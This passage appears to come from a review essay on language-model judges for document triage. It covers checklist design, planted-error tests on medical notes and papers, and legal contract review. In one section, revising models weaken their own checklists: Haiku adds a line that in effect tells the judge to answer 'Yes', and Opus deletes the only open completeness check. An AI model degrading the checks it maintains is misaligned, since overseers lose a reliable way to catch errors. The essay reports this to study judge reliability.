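However, the paragraph describing a correct report worked as well as the separate questions. The gain came from giving the model that description, and dividing it into items added no measurable benefit. The perfect catch rate is also unsurprising because the researchers wrote the items with the planted problems in mind. When they tested 12 reports that omitted a real problem outside the planned scenario, all 12 passed the hand-written checklist.

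These reports were only a few sentences long, and separate questions may help more with a 40-page document. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) used longer material, planting single failures in the work logs and final reports of AI research agents and having models score both the original and the damaged copy. Judging individual steps or passages worked better than scoring the whole, which gives some support to splitting a long document. Even so, no model scored the original higher in more than 55% of pairs for any of the three broad groups of failure. Ties counted as misses, so coarse scoring may partly explain these low rates.

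The case for giving each item its own call is weaker. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran judges on nine sets of human-labelled material, with items in separate calls and with items grouped together. They reached the same main conclusions either way, which fits Lee and colleagues' pilot. Neither result covers long reports, but a team could reasonably start with several items per call and test whether separate calls find more.

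### A better detector or a stricter one?

Asgari and colleagues repeated the comparison on two human-labelled datasets. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, some with factual errors. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries that models wrote from supplied sources, some with invented content. Opus wrote ten general checklist items for each dataset, such as whether the text contradicts its source, and ranked them by importance.

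The last column below gives sensitivity divided by the false-flag rate. As in the earlier arithmetic, a flag multiplies the odds of a real problem by this ratio.

| Dataset and design | Sound texts passed | Flawed texts caught | Effect of a flag on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, overall judgment | 91.1% | 76.0% | × 8.5 |
| SummEdits, 3 items | 86.3% | 77.4% | × 5.6 |
| SummEdits, 6 items | 79.5% | 80.8% | × 3.9 |
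| SummEdits, 10 items | 76.7% | 83.6% | × 3.6 |
| RAGTruth, overall judgment | 80.6% | 88.1% | × 4.5 |
| RAGTruth, 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% | × 4.1 |
| RAGTruth, 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% | × 2.2 |
| RAGTruth, 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% | × 1.6 |

In both datasets, the longer lists caught more flawed texts than the overall judgment, but the texts they flagged were less likely to be flawed. This mostly reflects greater strictness, which a team could also get by telling the model to fail anything doubtful. The strongest evidence for dividing the judgment comes from the three-item list on RAGTruth, which cut the share of missed flaws from 11.9% to 7.5% and failed only about three more sound texts in every hundred.

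The ten-item list did badly on RAGTruth because one item prohibited conclusions that go beyond the source. That item failed 21 or 22 of the 40 sound answers to questions, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages takes some inference, which the human annotators had accepted. Layout also mattered here. When Sonnet read the same ten items as one paragraph, it passed 75% of sound texts instead of 41%, because a model giving one verdict could overlook a borderline inference, whereas a single "No" failed the text when every item had to pass.

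A longer list may still be the right choice for triage if a missed problem would do serious harm and reviewers have time for the extra flags. But a higher catch rate alone does not show that the checklist has made the model better at distinguishing good work from bad.

### When accuracy rewards failing everything

People often test judges by planting defects, so most of the documents in the test set are flawed. This can easily hide that a checklist is too strict, because a checklist that fails every document still gets most of its verdicts right.

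Asgari and colleagues also tested a second model-written checklist, a draft with about eight items per system, on a larger set of 108 reports. It caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The hand-written list passed 97.2% of correct reports. It caught 83.3% of flawed ones, because this set included the 12 unplanned omissions. Applying these rates to test sets with different shares of flawed reports gives the following accuracies.

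| Share of reports that are flawed | Model-written draft | Hand-written list | Failing every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 52% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | 96% | 10% |

When 90% of the reports in a test set are flawed, the nearly useless draft checklist scores higher than the hand-written one, and failing every report unread scores higher than both. If only one report in ten were flawed, the draft would send almost every report to reviewers. Separate figures for the share of correct reports passed and the share of flawed reports caught avoid this problem, because neither depends on the proportion of flawed reports.

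### Allowing one "No"

One apparent fix for an over-strict checklist is to let a report pass with one unfavourable answer. This raised the share of correct reports that the draft checklist passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the model's answers unchanged. Three rounds of rewording the items had left that share at 5.6%.

The item-by-item answers for the payroll system show that the hand-written list caught five of the six flawed reports, but four of those five failed only one item. If a report could pass with one "No", the list would catch only one of the six, for the same reason that waiting for two flags worked badly in the 12-item example.

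The relaxed rule helps when bad items cause most of the failures, but it hides real problems when the items are good. Finding and removing the bad items makes more sense.

### Working out which items earn their place

To identify bad checklist items, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the items that failed it, so each of n items receives 1/n. This share is credit if the report is flawed and blame if it is correct. Counting each item's failures would not identify the bad items, because several items may fail the same report for the same reason.

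Take a report on the payroll system that invents a second exposed folder, on the backup account. One version of the checklist had eight items, and three of them failed this report:

- item 2, which forbids placing any public exposure on the wrong account
- item 4, which forbids claiming that the backup account is exposed
- item 8, which forbids invented findings

Items 2, 4 and 8 each get a third of the credit for the failure. If the eight items are added to an empty checklist in random order, the report fails as soon as one of these three is added. Each is equally likely to be the first of the three added, so each causes the failure in a third of all orders. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. Calculating it normally requires considering every combination of players, but under the all-must-pass rule it reduces to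 1/n for each of n failed items.

This report would still fail if only item 4 were removed, because it also fails items 2 and 8. The report that omits the logging problem fails only item 5, so item 5 gets the full credit, and the report would pass if that item were deleted. The researchers call this a unique catch.

Across all reports, the items' credits add up to the number of flawed reports the checklist catches, and their blame adds up to the number of correct reports it fails. Both should be recalculated after each deletion, because two items may each be safe to remove only if the other stays. An item with no credit may cover a problem that no report in the sample had.

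Only failed reports produce credit or blame. In a triage system, the reviewer's decisions on flagged documents would therefore supply all the labels this calculation needs. Those decisions would not reveal problems that every checklist item missed.

### When a model revises its own checklist

It takes less effort to improve a checklist by having a model look for gaps and ambiguous wording. Asgari and colleagues tried this for four rounds, starting from two lists: the hand-written one, and the model-written draft after Opus had revised it once using 36 reports with pass-or-fail labels. Opus's revision removed the demands for advice and added an open question about whether the report mentions every other weakness in the inventory. It raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to over 80%, and the open question caught all 12 unplanned omissions.

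| Model revising the list | Correct reports passed (hand-written list, 97.2% at the start) | Unplanned omissions caught (list revised from labels, 100% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, number of items fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, allowed only to delete or merge items | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written list became too strict, mainly because the models added requirements for advice on fixing the problems. The other list could no longer catch surprises. Opus removed the open question from nearly every system's list, once calling it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet kept a completeness question but replaced its open wording with a list of expected items. For some systems, Haiku added a statement to the question that the inventory contained no further weaknesses, in effect instructing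 the judge to answer "Yes".

A reviser looking for ambiguity will remove a vague question, but here the vague question was the only item that could catch an omission nobody had anticipated. Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had caught a problem that no other item caught, and only 2 had ever contributed to failing a correct report.

Tests that the model wrote did not expose the problem. In another experiment, the model wrote 72 sample reports with the verdicts it expected, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round. The checklist still failed 94% of the correct real reports, because the model's examples of good reports included the unnecessary advice.

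The same drift appeared on the human-labelled data. On RAGTruth, revising the checklist from 48 labelled texts raised the share of sound texts that passed from 43% to 71%, and the checklist still caught almost as many flawed texts. One round of self-review then lowered the share to 46%. Deleting and merging items was safer, but on SummEdits it still lowered the share from 78% to 71%, because the merged items were longer and combined more requirements.

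The most reliable safeguard froze every item that came from a person or from labelled examples. It also used the credit calculation to block harmful additions and the deletion of items that caught problems no other item did. This kept nine of ten revised checklists within five points of their starting quality on the cloud reports, but it recovered only about half of the loss on SummEdits.

The drop from 97% to 6% is far too large to be noise, even with only 36 correct reports. It is less certain how well the result generalises, because the researchers invented the cloud systems and used only Claude models as judges and revisers. Other models may prefer different additions. A team that uses any model to maintain its checklist should still keep some labelled documents, including sound ones, and rerun them after every change.

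### Agreement is not detection

Much of the enthusiasm for checklists comes from evidence that they make model judges agree more with each other. In CheckEval, Lee and colleagues found that yes/no items raised agreement between judges of summaries from 0.09 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges' average correlation with human ratings rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.48, and the best model's rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

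*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* tested eight models with six ways of generating a checklist and measured the results against human judgments. When picking the better of two answers, six of the eight models did worst with no checklist. The paper also tested using a checklist only where a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed. It found significant differences in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and method when models picked the better of two answers, and in none when they scored a single answer from 1 to 5.

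They then took the checklists that had moved scores away from the human ones and removed one item at a time. About 40% of the removals brought the scores closer to the human ones, mostly by a small amount. Yet the researchers read the most harmful items and judged over 85% of them to be reasonable questions. The human scores may be part of the problem, as the annotators' scores correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. The models are also old (the largest is GPT-4o), and newer ones may gain more or less from a checklist.

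These two studies are compatible because agreement between judges and agreement with people are different measurements. Neither measures how well judges detect problems, which requires documents whose problems are already known. Two models that clear every document would agree perfectly but find no problems. Judges can also answer a clear question consistently when it is the wrong question. Asgari and colleagues' three judges gave matching verdicts on about 99% of reports, although one of the checklists they applied failed 94% of correct reports.

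*SESSE* (2026) describes a method in which models vote separately on each criterion. It argues that separate votes show which criterion two judges disagree on, which a single verdict does not. A reviewer with a disputed flag could go straight to that criterion, though this helps only where the judges disagree.

The shared errors that Kohli found also appear when models give graded ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a much cheaper commercial model that returns probabilities without writing any text. On all seven datasets with graded ratings, these judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, agreement was 0.38 between the judges and 0.18 with the labels. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been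 independent. Some of the human labels may be wrong, and people may apply unwritten conventions that no model could have access to.

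## Planted-error tests of what model reviewers miss

In a planted-error test, researchers put known errors into real documents and count how many a model reports. This can reveal missed problems that a comparison with human labels cannot, because the people who wrote the labels may have overlooked the same problems. Some of the planted errors are false statements or altered numbers. Others are deletions, such as removing the sentence that explains how a study calculated its main measure. Because the researchers know where every error is, they can measure the model's sensitivity to each type separately.

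Planted-error tests cannot measure how common errors are in ordinary documents, because the researchers choose how many to plant. Counting natural errors is also difficult. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes by commercial AI scribes, which are programs that draft a doctor's note from a medical consultation. They confirmed at least one error in 31% of the notes. In a sample they re-reviewed, the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard applied.

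Many planted-error tests don't measure false flags either. A comment on an unaltered passage might be a false flag or might identify a real flaw in the original, and it takes an expert to tell which. The planted errors may also be unrepresentative, especially when a model writes them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote errors into research papers and another vetted them. The researchers warn that this method may favour mistakes that models notice easily. They checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid.

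### Missing facts in medical notes

AI scribes often leave things out. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven products in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* and found that omissions were the most common error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads both the transcript and the note can detect omissions.

For each consultation, models listed the facts in the transcript and repaired a clinician's note until it contained them all. The researchers then made copies of the repaired notes with one error each. In the main test set, 293 copies lacked a fact, such as a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and 202 contained an added or altered statement. The set also included 112 error-free notes to measure false alarms.

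They gave these notes to eight judge designs, which differed in whether the judge checked only accuracy or also completeness, gave a verdict or a score, and answered once or eight times. They first measured how often a judge rated a flawed note below its error-free version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79–94% when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% when a fact was missing.

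In practice, a reviewer has no error-free version of the note to compare it with. When given one note at a time, none of the eight designs could usefully distinguish notes with an omission from complete ones.

The researchers tried five kinds of remedy. Asking about completeness, asking for a score and asking eight times each helped slightly in the paired comparison. On single notes, they mainly changed how many notes the judge flagged, including complete ones.

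The fourth remedy was to reword the judge's instructions. The researchers tried this on a judge they already used in production, which had been told that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help. Then adding a request to report significant omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12% of complete notes.

For the fifth, software rewrote the prompts and kept the versions that scored better. One new prompt gained five percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored two points lower than the original on 47 new ones.

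Fox and colleagues think these remedies failed because an omission leaves no text to point at. A judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but when asked "Is anything missing?" it has nothing specific to look for.

Listing the facts first did help. In the researchers' pipeline, one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and the model then checks whether each fact is in the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

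A second method puts a similar procedure into a single prompt. The automatic search had already written this prompt, but the judge had been running with no reasoning and a short answer limit, so it had no room to follow the instructions. The prompt worked once the researchers raised the limits.

The last column below shows how much a flag multiplies the odds that a note has an omission, calculated as before from the two rates beside it.

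| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, one verdict | 9.6% | 8.9% | × 1.1 |
| Accuracy and completeness, one verdict | 40.3% | 31.8% | × 1.3 |
| Accuracy and completeness, average of eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | × 1.3 |
| Production judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | × 2.1 |
| List and check facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | × 6 |
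| List, grade and check facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | × 9 |

Having the list explains only part of the improvement. When a judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, its result in the paired comparison rose from 57% to 63%. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, the result reached 79%. Averaging those verdicts into a score lost much of the gain because it diluted the effect of the one missing fact. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the averaged score caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 20.6% for the rule about critical facts.

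An item such as "Does the report give the number of people in the comparison group?" specifies what to look for, which is also why dividing the standard helped Zhang's judges. A catch-all item such as "Is anything important missing?" repeats the question that failed here.

Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. The pipeline was also poor at recognising invented content, so it needs a separate accuracy check. The researchers built the test by listing facts from transcripts, so the test may favour methods that do the same, although a simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well in the paired comparison.

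The pipeline's advantage may be smaller with other models. The main results come from one family of GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same gap between detecting wrong content and detecting missing content. On the notes used for a direct comparison, Gemini caught 16.5% of omissions when simply asked for a score, while the pipeline caught 22.1% with Gemini doing its final check. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

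Error rates also changed on real scribe notes. The pipeline flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of notes in which the earlier census had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census criteria were too strict to include. A team using either method would need to set its threshold using its own documents.

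### Whether people do better

Fox and colleagues did not test people on these notes. They cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors caught wrong and missing content at similar rates. Fox and colleagues call the comparison only indicative because the task and the texts were different.

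The small number of errors is another reason for caution. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care doctors edited 18 drafts, four of which contained an error. One draft misspelt a drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two failed to recognise emergencies, one a possible blood clot and the other a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child. If those last two count as missing content, the comparison uses only two messages of each kind.

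The evidence is stronger that the doctors missed most errors of both kinds. At least 65% of them missed each error, and 35–45% sent each faulty message unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

People may do better when they have the source document. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians who had it found about half of the omissions. That rate is still too low to assume that a person skimming material a model has cleared will find the gaps the model missed.

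### A hundred errors in ten papers

Missing content was also the hardest kind of error to find in research papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make the test harder.

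The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, caught 71 of the final 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one of these, Litvak had removed from a paper the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors reported only the results that suited them.

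The 11 listed systems tend to miss the same errors, as Kohli's models did. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of errors missed by all 11 would have been well below one. Combining results from different systems still helped more than rerunning the same ones. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs found no additional errors.

Pooling adds reading time, which this test cannot fully measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, or about 51 comments per paper. The 11 systems together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Catching 22 more errors therefore took 3,129 more comments, about 142 per error. At a minute per comment, reading them all would take a person about six hours per paper, compared with 51 minutes for GPT-5.5's comments alone. Running all nine general-purpose configurations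 cost only about $2 per paper, so the main burden is the reader's time.

Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct. GPT-5.5's precision could therefore be anywhere from about 14%, if all its other comments were wrong, to close to 100%, if they all identified real flaws in the original papers.

Merging duplicates would shorten the list, perhaps considerably. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The overlap was 21% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3% for pairs of people. By that measure, a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a second person does.

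Litvak's systems wrote general reviews. A checklist might have caught some of the seven gaps, though Litvak did not test this. An item such as "Does the paper state that it reports all measures and exclusions?" would tell a model to look for one of them.

### Problems a model sees but does not report

A narrow question can also stop a model from mentioning a problem it would otherwise report. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as trapped air in the chest compressing the heart. Four models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku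 4.5 in 53%.

The models could evidently recognise the danger, and they usually did the requested work well. But a reviewer who receives only the answer about the nodule has no reason to suspect that anything else is wrong, even if it is reasonable to say that the models were simply following instructions.

In a checklist review, a model answers hundreds of narrow questions. Suppose a section of a safety report gives the size of the comparison group and mentions that the researchers excluded the participants who did best. A model asked whether the group size is present can correctly answer "yes" and ignore the exclusion. If no item covers exclusions, the section passes, even though the model has read the sentence about them 28 times.

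Shin also varied the number of questions about the nodule, using 24 of the scan descriptions. The models always reported the dangerous finding when asked no narrow question, and almost never did when asked one. With three narrow questions, Haiku reported it in 88% of cases, while the OpenAI models still never did. Grouping several items in one call may therefore help some models, but it is not a dependable fix.

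Newer models varied just as much. When asked about the nodule, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding, although few of its answers were usable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96% of cases, even when told to report only the nodule. The descriptions were short and artificial, so a team would have to test its own model on its own material.

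### Adding an open question

The obvious remedy is to add a checklist item such as "Is there any other serious problem here?" Shin tested something close to this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original scan descriptions and GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, and asking it to flag any critical finding the reports had left out. GPT-4o mini had omitted the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and Sonnet flagged it in every one. When asked only about the nodule, Sonnet had itself left out about half of such findings, so the wording of the request mattered a great deal.

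On 24 similar descriptions with no second dangerous finding, Sonnet raised three false alerts. They concerned the follow-up advice or minor omissions, and none reported a nonexistent emergency. For a 20-section safety report, asking an open question about each section would add 20 calls to the original 560. At the same false-alert rate, a reviewer would get two or three extra false flags per report, which seems worth accepting for a chance to catch problems outside the checklist. The rate could be much higher for long technical sections, where a model can find something to criticise on almost any page.

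This remedy works for problems that are visible in the text. For missing content, Fox and colleagues' results suggest that an open question will help little unless it gives the model something to compare the document with. The open question in Asgari and colleagues' checklist did this by referring the judge to the system's inventory. A reviewer who has a source document can have a model list the source's facts and check the report for each one. Without a source, the checklist has to name what a good report should contain.

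### Problems that span sections

Even when asked an open question, a model reviewing one section cannot find a mismatch like the one between the participant numbers on pages 6 and 31 unless it has some information from the rest of the document.

OpenAIReview, one of the systems Nguyen and colleagues tested, supplies this information in a running summary of the paper's definitions, assumptions and claims so far. The model reviews one passage at a time, with the summary and the neighbouring passages as context. When it reaches page 31, it can notice the contradiction if the summary includes the earlier number.

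Using GPT-5.5, this system caught 71.6% of the errors planted in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% when the same model read each paper in a single pass. The improvement was largest for errors that depend on context.

| Type of planted error | Whole paper in one pass | Passage by passage with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
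| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to the mathematics | 45.8% | 47.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues credit the running summary for the gain, but they did not test the system without it. OpenAIReview also gives the model a list of things to check and tends to produce more comments, and either could explain part of the gain. The results also do not separate contradictions between distant pages from errors that a reader could spot within a paragraph. They support splitting a document if each piece comes with context, but they don't show how often this method catches a mismatch between passages 25 pages apart.

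Another system, 'coarse, has separate agents review the sections in parallel, while one more agent looks at the paper as a whole. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught 20.7% of the errors, compared with 31.0% for a single pass and 55.8% for OpenAIReview. Reviewing sections separately may not fully explain the low score, because 'coarse keeps only the five to ten most important comments per paper and may have found more errors than it reported.

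Giving a model everything at once also has problems. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues studied had access to the full paper, its supplementary files and its code. Most of the reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from three weaknesses, one of which was losing track of content across long papers and supplements. A model with this weakness may report that something is missing when it is in an appendix.

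A checklist system could check facts such as participant numbers without relying on the model's memory. Each check already returns a quotation, so a later call could collect every quotation about the number of participants and look for conflicts. This would catch only the contradictions that someone had thought to look for.

Model reviewers can miss that a fact is gone from its proper section when the note still states it elsewhere. In 57 of the flawed notes, Fox and colleagues had removed a fact from its main place but left another full mention of it, nearly always under a different heading. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A judge could reasonably pass a note that still contains the fact, but a doctor who checks only the allergy list will not see an allergy mentioned in the treatment plan. A checklist that accepts a "yes" based on any section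 has the same weakness. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong there. A checklist can do this by stating in each item where the fact should appear.

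## Evaluations in legal practice

Lawyers used checklists to review long documents, and sorted large collections into files to read and files to set aside, well before language models could do either. The checklist half of checklist triage resembles contract review, in which a junior lawyer checks an agreement against a list of points, such as whether it caps liability, and reports the clauses a senior colleague should look at. The triage half resembles discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents the other has asked for. For discovery, a team sorts a collection that can run to millions of files. Contract review and discovery are both large markets, and several of the evaluations below come from people who sell the tools or advise on their use.

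### Finding clauses in a contract

*CUAD* (2021) compares the lowest level of contract review to looking for needles in a haystack, because a lawyer reads hundreds of pages to find a few relevant clauses. The dataset contains 510 contracts, in which law students supervised by experienced lawyers labelled 13,101 clauses.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 41 types of clause, using 102 of these contracts. Each model received the whole contract and a question such as "Is a party's liability uncapped?", and had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". For 70% of the questions, the contract had no relevant clause. Four of the models were commercial models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and the other 15 were small open models and variants of them.

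The paper reports F1 and F2 scores, which both combine precision and recall, with F2 giving more weight to recall. GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1, at 0.644. Both scores are needed to work out which kind of error a model makes, using recall = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1). The first and last columns below come from that calculation and assume that the scores pool all the questions.

| Model | Existing clauses quoted in full | Existing clauses answered "no related clause" | Absent clauses for which the model quoted something |
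|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 7% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 3% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B (a compressed version) | 35% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31% | 0% | 85% |

Liu and colleagues counted a quotation as a miss if it left out any of the labelled text. That is a harsh standard for triage, because a partial quotation can still take the reviewer to the right page. GPT-4.1's sensitivity for triage is between 69% and 93%, depending on how many of its incomplete answers pointed to the right place.

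Gemma 3 4B quoted something in answer to about 85% of the questions that had no answer, so a lawyer relying on it would have to check nearly everything. This tendency would also explain why the model never denied the existence of a clause that was there, a result the paper calls impressive.

The harm from a false "no related clause" depends on the checklist item. If the item covers a danger, such as uncapped liability, the false answer hides it. If the item covers a protection, such as a requirement to carry insurance, the false answer only leads a lawyer to look for a clause that exists. For protections, the dangerous error is a quotation that doesn't answer the question, because it makes a missing protection seem present. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never missed a clause, but it quoted something for about half of the absent ones, so it would suit checks for dangers much better than checks for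 protections.

The averages also hide large differences between clause types. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on easy items such as the governing law, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. These clauses are rare and expensive to miss, so a team that chose a model by its average score could get one that misses the clauses a lawyer most needs help finding.

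Liu and colleagues liken the best models to junior legal assistants, but they did not test human assistants on the same questions. The published paper lists one author at Amazon and one at ByteDance, and the evaluation included neither company's own models.

### Drafting errors and one-sided terms

Before the parties sign a contract, a lawyer usually reads it one last time for mistakes, which lawyers call scrubbing. *ContractScrub*, a 2026 benchmark, tests models on this task using contracts prepared by experienced lawyers. The errors include misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language. Only one frontier model exceeded 0.60 in average recall, although such models do well on general tests of long documents.

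*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report by the information company Thomson Reuters on its own language model, gives newer scores. It describes a set of 44 contracts in which nine lawyers recorded the existing defects and inserted more. That record should make it possible to tell false flags from real flaws in the original text.

| Model | Score on ContractScrub |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% |
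| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, the model that Thomson is built on | 40.9% |

Thomson Reuters sells software to lawyers and has an interest in how its model compares, but three competitors scored higher than its model in this evaluation. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may understate what the best models can do now. The scores also don't measure how often the models flag sound clauses, which a lawyer would then have to reread.

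Many of these errors span sections. For example, a lawyer cannot tell that clause 14 misuses "Affiliate" without knowing how clause 1 defines it. A program can easily extract the definitions and a table of contents and supply them with each check, so contracts are relatively well suited to section-by-section review.

Judging whether a clause is fair to the client is harder than proofreading it. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a report from October on an open model for Japanese law, includes a review test built from twelve model contracts from the Japan Patent Office and the economy ministry. The points a good review should raise came from experts' commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of them, and every open model the team tried covered between 17% and 27%. Opus also graded the answers, so its score may be too high.

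The experts' points were used only to score the models' output, and the models were not given them as questions. The low scores therefore apply to open-ended review, and a model given the points as a checklist might do much better.

The team also tried training its model on planted problems, inserting one of 26 one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party or payment after more than 60 days, into each of 322 sound clauses. Learning to spot these terms did not help the model raise the experts' points, which were largely about consequences for a start-up, such as effects on a later sale or stock market listing. A good score on planted errors can therefore be weak evidence that a model notices what an experienced reviewer would care about.

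### Clearing the answers that score well

Nobody acted on the models' verdicts in those tests. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), estimated what would happen if lawyers skipped the answers that a model approved. The researchers worked at Robin AI, which makes contract-review software, and at Amazon Web Services.

The system evaluates another model's answers to questions about a contract. It splits each answer into separate points and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important points the answer left out and labels them missing. For example, one answer about payment terms correctly gave a deadline of 45 days, but the system labeled as missing the point that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late.

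The labels produce two scores. Correctness is the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and incorrect points. Relevance is an F1 score that falls when an answer contains irrelevant points or lacks necessary ones. The system clears an answer if its correctness is 1 and its relevance reaches a threshold.

| | Robin AI's own test set | Contracts from LegalBench, a public benchmark |
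|---|---|---|
| Relevance threshold | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Answers cleared | 270 of 870 | 51 of 150 |
| Estimated hours of lawyers' time, before and after | 107 and 74 | 8.3 and 5.5 (one of two reviewers) |
| Lawyers' average correctness score for cleared answers | 0.97 to 1.00, by contract type | 0.96 |
| Lawyers' average relevance score for cleared answers | 0.91 to 0.97, by contract type | 0.86 |

Across all nine contract types, the estimated time saving was about 31%. The paper's advertised saving of up to 50% applies to non-disclosure agreements, the easiest type. The 31% figure is the share of answers cleared, used as an estimate because nobody timed a team that used the system this way.

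The cleared answers look very accurate, but usually more than 90% of all answers were fully correct before any triage. In one part of the company's test set, lawyers labelled 2,144 points and found only 24 incorrect. With so few errors, almost any rule for clearing answers would produce an accurate set. Enguehard and colleagues do not report the lawyers' scores for the answers that the system sent to review, so readers cannot tell how much better than chance its selection was.

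For the LegalBench contracts, the researchers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand because the models produced too few. The triage results cover 150 answers, which is the total without those 20. Including them would have tested much more strongly whether the system mistakenly clears wrong answers.

Missing content was a far bigger problem than false statements. Lawyers labelled 901 of the 2,144 points correct and 857 missing, so the answers contained only about half of the points they should have.

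Incomplete answers can also meet the threshold. An answer with four correct points, no irrelevant ones and two missing has a recall of two thirds and a relevance score of exactly 0.80, so the system would clear it. At the 0.85 threshold, an answer could still pass with about a quarter of the required points missing. That may be acceptable for a summary of routine leases, but a lawyer might reasonably want any missing termination right to block clearance, whatever the average.

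Tuning the judge to agree with lawyers made it worse at identifying incorrect points. The team trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku, on the lawyers' labels, and its best prompt raised agreement to 82%. But that version labelled no points as incorrect, while the lawyers had found 24. Incorrect points were so rare that a judge could miss all of them and still agree with the lawyers most of the time.

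### Sorting a collection for the other side

Discovery searches have been measured for longer because the parties can argue in court about what a search missed. Lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within the other side's request. In triage terms, the search should flag responsive documents, and the documents it sets aside count as cleared.

In the 1990s, teams of lawyers read the documents one by one. Keyword searches came next, followed in the 2010s by technology-assisted review, in which a classifier learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts their decisions on the rest. In active learning, a form of this method, the classifier keeps choosing new documents for the lawyers to review and learns from each decision. A generative model doesn't need to be trained on lawyers' decisions because it can read a written description of what counts as responsive and apply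 it to each document.

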